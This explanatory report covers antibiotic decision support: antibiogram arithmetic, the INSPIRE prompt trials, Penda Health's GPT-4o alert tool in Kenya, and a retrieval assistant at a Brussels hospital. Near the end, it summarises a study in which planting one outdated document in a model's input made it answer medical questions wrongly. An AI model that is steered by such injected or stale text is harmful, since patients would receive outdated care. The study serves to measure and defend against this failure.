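Hospitals track resistance in an *antibiogram*, a table with a row for each kind of bacterium and a column for each drug. Each cell shows the share of recent samples in which the drug could stop the bacterium. Infection specialists and pharmacists use the table and national guidelines to write the hospital's antibiotic guide, which names a first-choice drug for each common infection.

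Several bacteria can cause the same illness, so the antibiogram does not directly show how often a drug will fail. Suppose *E. coli* causes 70% of a hospital's urinary infections and resists a certain drug in 10% of cases. Other bacteria cause the remaining 30% and resist it in 30% of cases. The chance that the drug fails is then

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

At a second hospital, where *E. coli* causes only half the infections, the figure would be 20% even if each kind of bacterium were as resistant as at the first. The figures can also be too high for ordinary patients, because doctors may take cultures mainly from people who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed.

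### Adding one patient's history

A local guide gives the same first choice to most patients with the same infection, but some of them are much more likely than others to carry resistant bacteria. One warning sign is an earlier culture that grew them. Bayes' rule, which the Leeds program used for abdominal pain, combines this fact with the local rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

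new odds = odds from the local rate × strength of the evidence.

If 40% of patients with a resistant infection have an earlier resistant culture on record, compared with 8% of patients whose infection is not resistant, then such a culture multiplies the odds that a patient's infection is resistant by five. This ratio of the two shares measures the strength of the evidence.

At a hospital where 10% of infections resist the drug, the starting odds of resistance are 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. An earlier resistant culture multiplies the odds by five, to 0.56, which is a probability of 0.56/1.56, or 36%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a resistant infection, and 40 of those have an earlier resistant culture. Another 72 of the remaining 900 patients also have one, so 40 of the 112 patients with such a culture have a resistant infection.

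| | Hospital where 10% of infections are resistant | Hospital where 30% are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an earlier resistant culture | 36% | 68% |
| Patient without one | 7% | 22% |

If doctors at both hospitals give the broad-spectrum drug when the risk is above 10%, patients with an earlier resistant culture get it at both. Other patients can safely start on the standard drug only at the first hospital.

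A model trained on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, without data on which hospital each came from, would estimate a 14% risk for patients without an earlier resistant culture. It would be well calibrated across the two hospitals together, but its estimate for these patients would be too high at the first hospital, where their risk is 7%, and too low at the second, where it is 22%. With a threshold of 10%, the model would recommend the broad-spectrum drug to all of these patients at the first hospital, even though their risk is below the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, it would recommend the standard drug to all of them at the second, even though their risk is above it.

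The example assumes that an earlier resistant culture is equally strong evidence at both hospitals. In practice its strength depends on how long ago the laboratory found the bacteria and on how often each hospital takes cultures.

### How the INSPIRE prompts worked

Four large trials tested whether estimates of this kind could reduce the use of broad-spectrum drugs. All four are named INSPIRE (Intelligent Stewardship Prompts to Improve Real-time Empiric Antibiotic Selection) and took place at HCA Healthcare, the largest private system of community hospitals in the United States. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* and *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (both Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) report two trials that ran together in 59 hospitals. *INSPIRE Trial*, which covers skin infections, and *Improving Empiric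 Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (both Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) report two later trials that ran together in 92 hospitals.

The researchers randomised whole hospitals instead of patients. This design makes sense because a doctor who sees a prompt for one patient may learn from it and treat the next patient differently. About half the hospitals used the prompts, and their doctors also received teaching and feedback on their own prescribing. The other hospitals continued their usual efforts to limit antibiotics.

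The risk estimates came from decision trees, which sort past patients into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the patient has carried a certain bacterium before. A new patient's risk is the share of past patients in the same group who had the resistant bacteria. The researchers built a separate tree for each type of infection and each kind of bacteria, using the records of 927,008 patients in total. The pneumonia trees were built from the records of 199,903 patients at 140 HCA hospitals.

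The prompt appeared when a doctor in an emergency department or on an ordinary ward ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic for one of these infections within 72 hours of admission, and the patient's estimated risk was below 10%. For vancomycin orders, this was the risk of MRSA, a type of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. For cefepime orders, it was the risk of *Pseudomonas*, which standard drugs do not cover. The prompt recommended a standard antibiotic and let the doctor switch to ceftriaxone with one click. For abdominal infections, it also included a reminder to add metronidazole if needed. Doctors could still keep their original order.

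An expert panel chose the 10% threshold, which applied at every hospital. This threshold implies that the benefit of a needed broad-spectrum drug is nine times the harm of an unneeded one. Gohil and colleagues think a higher threshold might have reduced broad-spectrum use further and been just as safe.

The estimates used only HCA's records. If another company's hospital had found resistant bacteria in a patient, the prompt could label that patient low risk and recommend a drug that would not work. In the abdominal trial, the researchers therefore taught doctors to consider anything they knew from outside the record.

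### How much the hospital's own resistance rate mattered

Every hospital used the same decision trees, so the local resistance rate could affect a patient's estimate only if a tree included it. The researchers considered the rate when building the trees, along with more than 50 other variables in the first two trials and more than 60 in the abdominal trial. But a decision tree keeps only the variables that help separate patients, and the local rate may have added little once the tree used the patient's own history.

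Two results suggest that it added little. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patient's own history of resistant bacteria was the most consistent predictor in all the models, either alone or with a few other facts. In the abdominal trial, the models suggested that patients needed drugs against MRSA or *Pseudomonas* only if they met two conditions, neither of which depends on the hospital: they had carried these bacteria before, and they had had abdominal surgery in the past year.

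The trials used local rates more clearly in two other ways. Doctors at the hospitals with prompts learned how often patients there with the same infection had resistant bacteria. Gohil and colleagues note in the pneumonia trial that national guidance recommends giving doctors this information but hospitals rarely do. The researchers also used local rates of MRSA and *Pseudomonas* when matching similar hospitals before randomisation.

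Resistance was rare at these hospitals, which helps explain why the local rate made so little difference. In the pneumonia trial, fewer than 2% of patients with cultures had MRSA, and fewer than 2% had *Pseudomonas*. If the local rate is 1%, evidence that multiplies the odds by five raises the risk only to 4.8%, and it would have to multiply them by 11 to reach the 10% threshold. Hospitals with rates of 1% and 2% should therefore give most patients the same drug. The trees classified more than 96% of pneumonia patients and more than 98% of abdominal patients as low-risk. A hospital where 30% of infections are resistant could not rely on these results, and Gohil and colleagues warn that the prompts may not suit hospitals unlike the ones they studied.

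### What the trials found

The main measure was broad-spectrum drug use during the first three days, with each drug counted once for every day a patient received it, so two drugs on all three days counted as six. In the pneumonia trial, the figure fell from 614 to 429 per 1,000 patient days (to 70% of its earlier level) at the hospitals with prompts and from 633 to 615 (to 97%) at the others. Dividing 0.70 by 0.97 gives 0.72, a 28% reduction relative to the other hospitals.

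The table includes the urinary trial's result for drugs against *Pseudomonas*, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024*.

| | Pneumonia | Urinary infection | Skin infection | Abdominal infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals randomised | 59 | 59 | 92 | 92 |
| Patients, before and during the prompts | 96,451 | 127,403 | 118,309 | 198,480 |
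| Trial period with prompts | April 2019 to June 2020 | April 2019 to June 2020 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Reduction in broad-spectrum use | 28% | 17% | 28% | 35% |
| 95% confidence interval | 22% to 34% | 11% to 23% | 21% to 33% | 29% to 40% |
| Reduction in drugs against *Pseudomonas* | 32% | 21% | 28% | 39% |

The 35% reduction for abdominal infections comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between hospitals. The raw figures imply a reduction of about 30%.

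When the prompt appeared, doctors switched to a standard drug for only 591 of 4,718 pneumonia patients (12.5%) and in 1,255 of 10,256 cases of abdominal infection (12.2%). Most of the effect came from doctors choosing broad-spectrum drugs less often in the first place. In the pneumonia trial, doctors initially chose a broad-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients at hospitals with prompts, compared with 35.5% at the others. Doctors could have avoided the prompt by entering a different reason for the antibiotic, but they gave pneumonia as the reason equally often in both groups.

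The researchers cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teaching and feedback that came with them. They believe the prompts were important, because broad-spectrum antibiotic use fell within three months and teaching usually takes longer to work. That is plausible, but a hospital that installed the software without the teaching might see a smaller effect.

### Was it safe?

Fewer than 2% of the pneumonia and abdominal patients whom the trees rated low risk had a culture with resistant bacteria. In the pneumonia trial, 6.7% of patients at hospitals with prompts moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% at the others. Patients who started on standard drugs also switched to broad-spectrum ones slightly less often at the hospitals with prompts (10.8% against 11.9%). Length of stay did not differ significantly in the pneumonia, urinary or skin trials, and in the abdominal trial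 it met the researchers' standard for being no worse.

The abdominal trial's results on intensive care were less clear. In hospitals with prompts, 3.4% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 3.6% in hospitals without them. But after allowing for earlier differences between the groups, the estimated rate of transfer was 10% higher with the prompts, and the true effect could have been anything from a 1% decrease to a 23% increase. Gohil and colleagues call this result indeterminate, although they state in their conclusion that the prompts did not increase transfers.

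The main analyses of the pneumonia, urinary and abdominal trials also left out patients who moved to intensive care within two days of admission. The prompts were not meant for critically ill patients, but this rule also removes anyone who quickly got worse on a standard drug. In the pneumonia and abdominal trials, the results barely changed when the researchers included patients who moved on the second day.

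### Patients with cancer

A rule that is safe for most patients could still harm those with weak immune systems. People with cancer made up about 6% of the patients in the four trials. They spend a lot of time in hospitals and often take antibiotics for long periods, so they are more likely to carry resistant bacteria. Their infections can also be hard to judge, since these patients may not show the usual symptoms. Before the prompts, between 55% and 73% of the patients with cancer received a broad-spectrum drug, depending on the infection.

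The 2026 analysis looked at 36,861 patients with cancer.

| | Pneumonia | Urinary infection | Skin infection | Abdominal infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 9,923 | 10,074 | 4,187 | 12,677 |
| Resistant bacteria found, among patients with cultures | 5% | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| Reduction in broad-spectrum use | 27% | 24% | 17% | 24% |

The rates of 16% and 15% are above the 10% threshold, but the trees rated many of these patients low risk. This can happen because each tree estimated the risk only for the bacteria that the ordered drug was meant to treat, while the table counts every kind. Among cancer patients with a urinary infection whom the trees rated low risk, up to 9% had bacteria that resist ceftriaxone and similar drugs. With a 10% threshold, some patients will start on a drug that doesn't work. Some of these bacteria may have been harmless, however, because a culture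 cannot always show whether bacteria are causing an infection or merely living in the body.

Gohil and colleagues found no sign that the prompts harmed patients with cancer. Intensive care transfers, readmissions and lengths of stay were similar in the two groups, and the share of patients who died in hospital differed by less than one percentage point in each trial. However, the researchers did not design the trials to study cancer and identified these patients afterwards from discharge codes.

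The analysis cannot show whether the prompts were safe for patients with severe neutropenia, who have almost none of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, because it included far too few of them. They made up 2% to 6% of the cancer patients. In the pneumonia trial, 18 of 133 such patients died at hospitals with prompts and 13 of 106 at the others. National guidance recommends a drug against *Pseudomonas* for patients with neutropenia and a fever, so the trial let doctors override the prompt. A hospital that copies the system could instead turn off the prompt automatically for all of these patients.

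### What a language model would need

The INSPIRE trees can use only facts that the hospital has recorded in fixed fields. A language model can also use a letter from another hospital that mentions a resistant infection. But it needs somebody to supply the hospital's current resistance rates. Without them, it cannot determine whether the patient in the example above who had no earlier resistant culture has a risk of 7% or 22%.

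Telling the model the location is unlikely to be enough. The Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested still favoured American guidance when given the location, and local resistance rates are even harder to infer from a place name than a national guideline is. A hospital can instead use retrieval, in which software finds the relevant pages of the hospital's guide and gives them to the model with the question.

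The hospital could test such a system by giving it the same written patient case twice, once with a local resistance rate of 10% and once with 30%. The advice should change if the patient has no earlier resistant culture, but if the patient has one, the system should recommend the broad-spectrum drug both times. A system that recommends broad-spectrum drugs to everyone would pass with the patient who has an earlier resistant culture and fail with the patient who doesn't.

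The INSPIRE trials would not show that a language model is safe, even if it passed both tests, because they tested fixed trees with a fixed threshold. A language model may give the same facts different weight from one patient to the next.

### When the local guide is old or rests on few cultures

A local antibiotic guide can be worse than a national one if it is based on few samples. Suppose a small hospital has tested 30 samples of a bacterium in the past year and found that 6 of them, or 20%, resist a drug. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. With 60 resistant samples out of 300, the range would be about 16% to 25%. The hospital could combine samples from several years, but then the figure would be slower to show a recent rise in resistance.

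A hospital doesn't have to choose between its own rate and the national one, because it can combine them:

estimated rate = (r + m × q) / (n + m).

Here r is the number of resistant samples among n local ones, q is the national rate, and m is the number of local samples the national rate counts as. Suppose q is 10% and m is 50. The small hospital, with 6 resistant samples out of 30, gets an estimate of (6 + 5)/(30 + 50), or 14%. A large hospital with 120 resistant samples out of 600 has the same local rate of 20%, but its estimate is (120 + 5)/(600 + 50), or 19%. If both change their first-choice drug when estimated resistance passes 15%, the small hospital should keep the national choice and the large one should change. The value of m should be larger, giving the national rate more weight, when resistance varies less between hospitals.

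A local guide can also become outdated when the evidence changes, even if local resistance does not. New American guidance on pneumonia came out in October 2019, during the pneumonia trial, and encouraged doctors to start most patients on standard drugs. Use of these drugs then rose at both groups of hospitals. A system that still relied on a local guide from the previous year would have kept recommending the old treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that giving a language model outdated guidance can do active harm.

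National guidance should therefore take priority when the local guide is older and nobody has checked it against the new recommendations, or when the hospital has too few recent cultures to show that its resistance rate is different. It should also take priority on questions that local resistance does not affect, such as whether to give antibiotics to a patient who has bacteria in the urine but no symptoms. A hospital has good reason to depart from national guidance when many recent cultures from similar patients put local resistance clearly on the other side of the threshold, or when it cannot get the recommended drug. Once the patient's own culture result arrives, clinicians should normally use it instead of either guide to choose the drug.

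## A language-model safety check fitted to Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has adapted a general-purpose language model for them by adding Kenyan guidance to the model's instructions. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists for backup. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes.

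### What happens during a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of AI Consult, which dates from January 2025. The officer fills in the electronic record as usual. The record has five main parts: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. When the officer finishes typing in one part and clicks elsewhere, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which responds in less than three seconds on average.

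Each answer contains a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the plan as it is, but if they change it, the software checks the new version.

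In one case, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. A red alert flagged this, and the officer removed the drug.

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

### What the prompt contains

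Each part of the record has its own prompt, the fixed text that GPT-4o receives along with the patient's details. Each prompt describes the setting, defines the three colours and summarises relevant guidance. It also includes facts that a model trained mostly on text from other countries could easily get wrong.

| Local fact in the prompts | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics cannot do some tests that larger hospitals offer | An alert about a test the officer could not have ordered |
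| Nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins are first choices for urinary infections in Kenya, but co-trimoxazole is not | Approval of co-trimoxazole as a first choice |
| Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup | Treating it as a cephalosporin antibiotic because of its name |
| Arm circumference shows whether a young child is malnourished | A missed diagnosis of malnutrition |

Each prompt also includes invented patients labelled with the correct colour. A boy with mild pain low on the right side and a diagnosis of appendicitis gets yellow, because the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. A woman with fever, flank pain and a diagnosis of simple bladder infection gets red, because her kidneys are probably infected.

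Penda can change this text without retraining the model, but mistakes in it are easy to miss. For example, the published prompt for vital signs contradicts itself. It defines yellow to include a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level, but later lists the same omission as a reason for red.

### From fixed rules to a language model

In 2019 and 2020 Penda used a simpler system, which built decision trees into the record and reminded officers what to do for a few common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was also trying to improve care in other ways, so the reminders may not account for the whole increase. Officers still had trouble taking histories, diagnosing accurately and managing patients the rules did not cover.

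A language model can comment on any visit, but it is less predictable than a fixed rule. One officer complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". In another case, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is contraindicated in the first three months of pregnancy. A fixed rule could have blocked the drug if the record showed the pregnancy.

The first version of AI Consult, from 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers used it. The physicians found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. Officers adopted that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, though follow-up found no patient who had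 been harmed.

The model also misunderstood the local context in some responses. In one, it treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In another, it interpreted "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

Penda's own audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight cases, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards.

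### Fitting the alerts to local practice

AI Consult's threshold for an alert is a written description instead of a number. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for incomplete histories. The missing details were often reasonable to ask about, but acting on every alert would have required officers to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda relaxed the definition. The prompt now reserves red for omissions that prevent a proper diagnosis, such as no abdominal examination in a patient who may have appendicitis. Missing vital signs still trigger red, but a missing sexual history should not when the patient has a mild sore throat.

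After officers began using AI Consult with patients, Penda also stopped it from prompting for tests the clinics did not have and details the officers did not routinely collect.

Unlike a hospital adjusting a numerical sepsis score, Penda could not calculate the effect of a change in advance, so it had to try new wording and see what happened. It could also compare the colours with physicians' ratings of the same visits. The table shows how often physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave that part. It includes visits in which the tool ran silently.

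| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguished better visits from worse ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Physicians still found an error in a third of the visits that got a green tick for treatment. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

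### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report results for 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

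Of the study's 18 authors, 17 worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high error rates without the tool and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

The physicians could also judge only what officers wrote down. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and 55% of their notes lacked advice to the patient or a follow-up plan, compared with 63% for officers without it. An officer who had always given such advice but only started recording it with AI Consult would appear to have improved.

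The 16% and 13% reductions come from March and April, when Penda was also coaching officers and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved, compared with their colleagues. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the coaching, as in the INSPIRE trials.

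The study found no clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but fewer than 40% of patients answered.

### A randomised trial with two different answers

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether patients benefit. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

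The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included patients returning with unresolved symptoms or needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a reliable difference in either direction.

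The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, whether or not the officer uses the tool, the group with a larger share of its patients from those clinics will look worse.

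| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

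Differences between officers can have a similar effect. An officer who sees several hundred patients, many of them seriously ill, strongly influences the raw rate. The adjusted analysis reduces that influence because it accounts for similar results among patients of the same officer.

Public accounts of the trial give different impressions depending on which figure they use. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

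The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. Their adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

As in the earlier study, the officers' notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small; only 59 patients received a malaria drug, for example. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many illnesses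 in primary care get better without much treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change outcomes.

### Results at each clinic

The adjusted estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, and the combined odds ratio was 0.76, with a plausible range of 0.50 to 1.12. The range for each clinic was wide because there were only 196 failures in total, or about 12 per clinic. Kawangware had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected number of failures among those 24 patients is about 0.5.

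The result at 14 clinics is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used a statistical model that moves each clinic's estimate towards the average across all the clinics. This makes the clinics look more alike than separate analyses would.

The model also estimated how much the tool's true effect varied between clinics, using the standard deviation of the logarithm of the odds ratio. Its estimate was 0.22, which implies that about 95% of such clinics would have true odds ratios between

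0.76 × e^(−1.96 × 0.22) = 0.49 and 0.76 × e^(1.96 × 0.22) = 1.17.

But the standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 0.67, and the range would then run from 0.20 to 2.8. So although the trial found little variation between clinics, it could easily have missed one where the tool did harm.

### One thousand red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494, mostly safe and appropriate in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and plainly unsafe or inappropriate in 11. They then judged whether each officer's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified.

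| What the officer did | Alerts | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | Officer's choice justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 (8%) |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 918 | 40 | 42 | 284 (28%) |

The overall figure of 28% does not show the very large difference between officers who followed the advice and those who did not. In 487 of the 716 unjustified cases, the officer followed part of the advice, so the figure also does not mean that officers ignored good advice 72% of the time.

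Officers rejected 40% of the alerts that gave unsafe advice and 22% of those that gave safe advice, so they could partly tell the difference. But they still followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts at least in part, so a clinic cannot rely on its officers to stop every bad recommendation, even when they are free to reject it.

An officer may also have made a choice for a good reason that was not in the notes, such as the patient being unable to afford a test. The physicians could easily have judged that choice unjustified.

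Physicians in the 2025 study found errors in visits with green ticks. Those errors are better evidence of how often the tool missed a serious problem than a review of red alerts, which cannot measure that.

### How much did the Kenyan guidance help?

The trial compared officers who had a localised tool with officers who had no AI tool. No group used GPT-4o with a general prompt, so the trial could not measure how much the Kenyan guidance contributed. The better notes might have come mostly from the local instructions, or from any capable model that reminded officers to record more. The closest direct evidence comes from the written cases of Bergamaschi and colleagues, in which Gemini models followed the right regional guidance considerably more often when they were given it.

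Penda could test this without another large trial. It could run the Kenyan prompts and a general version on the same visits, hide the output from the treating clinicians, and ask Kenyan physicians to compare the advice without knowing which version produced it. If the general version often recommended unavailable tests or unsuitable drugs, the local text would be useful. Penda would still need a trial to find out whether that text made patients healthier.

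Comments from officers in the 2025 study suggest the localisation was useful but incomplete. Some asked for better coverage of locally available drugs and of Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Korom and colleagues found that adding local context to the prompt helped. They think a capable model may not need retraining for each setting, but they did not compare prompting with retraining.

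Similar results across Penda's clinics are also weak evidence about other health systems. All 16 clinics belong to one urban network that regularly audits its officers' work. A rural public clinic might not have the tests that Penda's prompts assume are available.

Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced without changing the prompts. But it had fitted the wording of the alerts to GPT-4o by trial and error, and a newer model might give red alerts more or less often with the same wording. Penda would need to run the new model silently and check its alerts before showing them to officers.

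## A language-model assistant that reads the hospital's protocols

Penda's Kenyan guidance is short enough to fit into a fixed prompt. A university hospital has far too many protocols for that, so software has to find the relevant pages for each question. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels has built an assistant that does this into its Epic patient records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how it works and how the staff used it.

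### What the assistant can read

The hospital runs the assistant on its own $400,000 server, so patient data stay inside its network. The language model is Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download. A doctor opens a chat window inside a patient's record and types a question. The software can draw on five sources to answer it.

| Source | What the model receives | Limit |
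|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, included every time | The date, the hospital's location, the clinician's role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, drugs and vaccinations | Only what staff entered in fixed fields |
| The hospital's notes and reports on the patient | Up to 20 signed documents | 50,000 characters in total |
| Records from other providers in Brussels | Discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports | The ten most recent |
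| The hospital's procedures and guidelines | Passages that resemble the question | No tables or images |
| Medical literature | Three documents that the model picks from search results | Selected parts of PubMed, a database of medical research |

Each medical fact comes with the date staff recorded it, so the model can treat older facts as less reliable. The doctor sees a list of sources below each answer and can open them without leaving the record.

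Griot and colleagues gave the local protocols the least attention. Most are complex PDF and Word files in French. They considered this collection incomplete and of secondary importance in clinical practice, so they used Microsoft's standard extraction software, which left out the images and tables. An assistant that is supposed to follow local protocols needs those tables, because many protocols put doses and cut-offs in them.

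### What the hospital measured

The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior doctors from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant every day, and five stopped after trying it. The assistant could search only the hospital's patient documents until the last week, when the team switched on the other sources, including the protocols. Doctors mostly asked for summaries (29.5% of 482 conversations), specific facts from the record (29.2%) or possible diagnoses (25.1%). Griot and colleagues mention only one question about a protocol, which concerned drug reimbursement.

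The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them came back at least once a week. In about 11% of the conversations, users asked for help with a clinical decision.

Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patients' outcomes or the time staff saved, because that would have required a controlled study. They also do not report how often the assistant found the right protocol or followed it. The only evidence of answer quality is users' ratings, which cover fewer than 1% of answers, 90 rated positively and 100 negatively. Even a positive rating did not always mean the answer was right. In the pilot, one doctor gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had failed to reproduce the details of an eye operation from a letter. Another doctor pointed out that it seemed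 to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Saint-Luc searches its protocols by meaning. Before anyone asks a question, software divides the documents into passages and turns each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software turns the doctor's question into numbers in the same way and compares it with the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

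similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (length of q × length of d).

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. A result close to 1 means the question and the passage are about the same thing. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Saint-Luc uses a more conventional search engine for the medical literature. The model writes a query and picks three results by their titles.

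The search may return the wrong document. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose up to five of 354 guideline titles for each written case. Its choices included the right guideline in 97% of the cases about treatment, where the diagnosis is usually known, but in only 56% of those where the task was to work out the diagnosis. The model found the right guideline more often when it could choose more titles, but beyond three titles the extra documents also brought in competing advice, which cancelled most of the gain.

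The search may also return an old version of the right document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about the same subject, so they get nearly the same similarity score, and the search cannot identify the one in force.

An outdated document can make a model wrong on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions on which official advice had reversed, 87 of them medical. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document. After it received one outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

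Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help, using 50 of the reversals and four older open models. Giving the models the date of the question made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. A hospital should therefore remove expired protocols from the search. If it has to keep them, it should label each with its expiry date, because a publication date is not enough.

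Finally, the software may find the right protocol but miss a fact about the patient. At Saint-Luc, the model doesn't receive a letter from another hospital if there are ten more recent ones. A recent letter about a broken wrist may not mention a drug reaction from years ago, although Griot and colleagues assumed that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to know about a patient's history.

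Even with the right page and all the facts, a model can fail to change its advice when it should. *MedGuideX* (2026) tested this by changing one fact in each of 100 written cases so that the same guideline called for a different action. A small model trained to follow guidelines gave the correct new action in 61 cases, and a comparison model did so in 54.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

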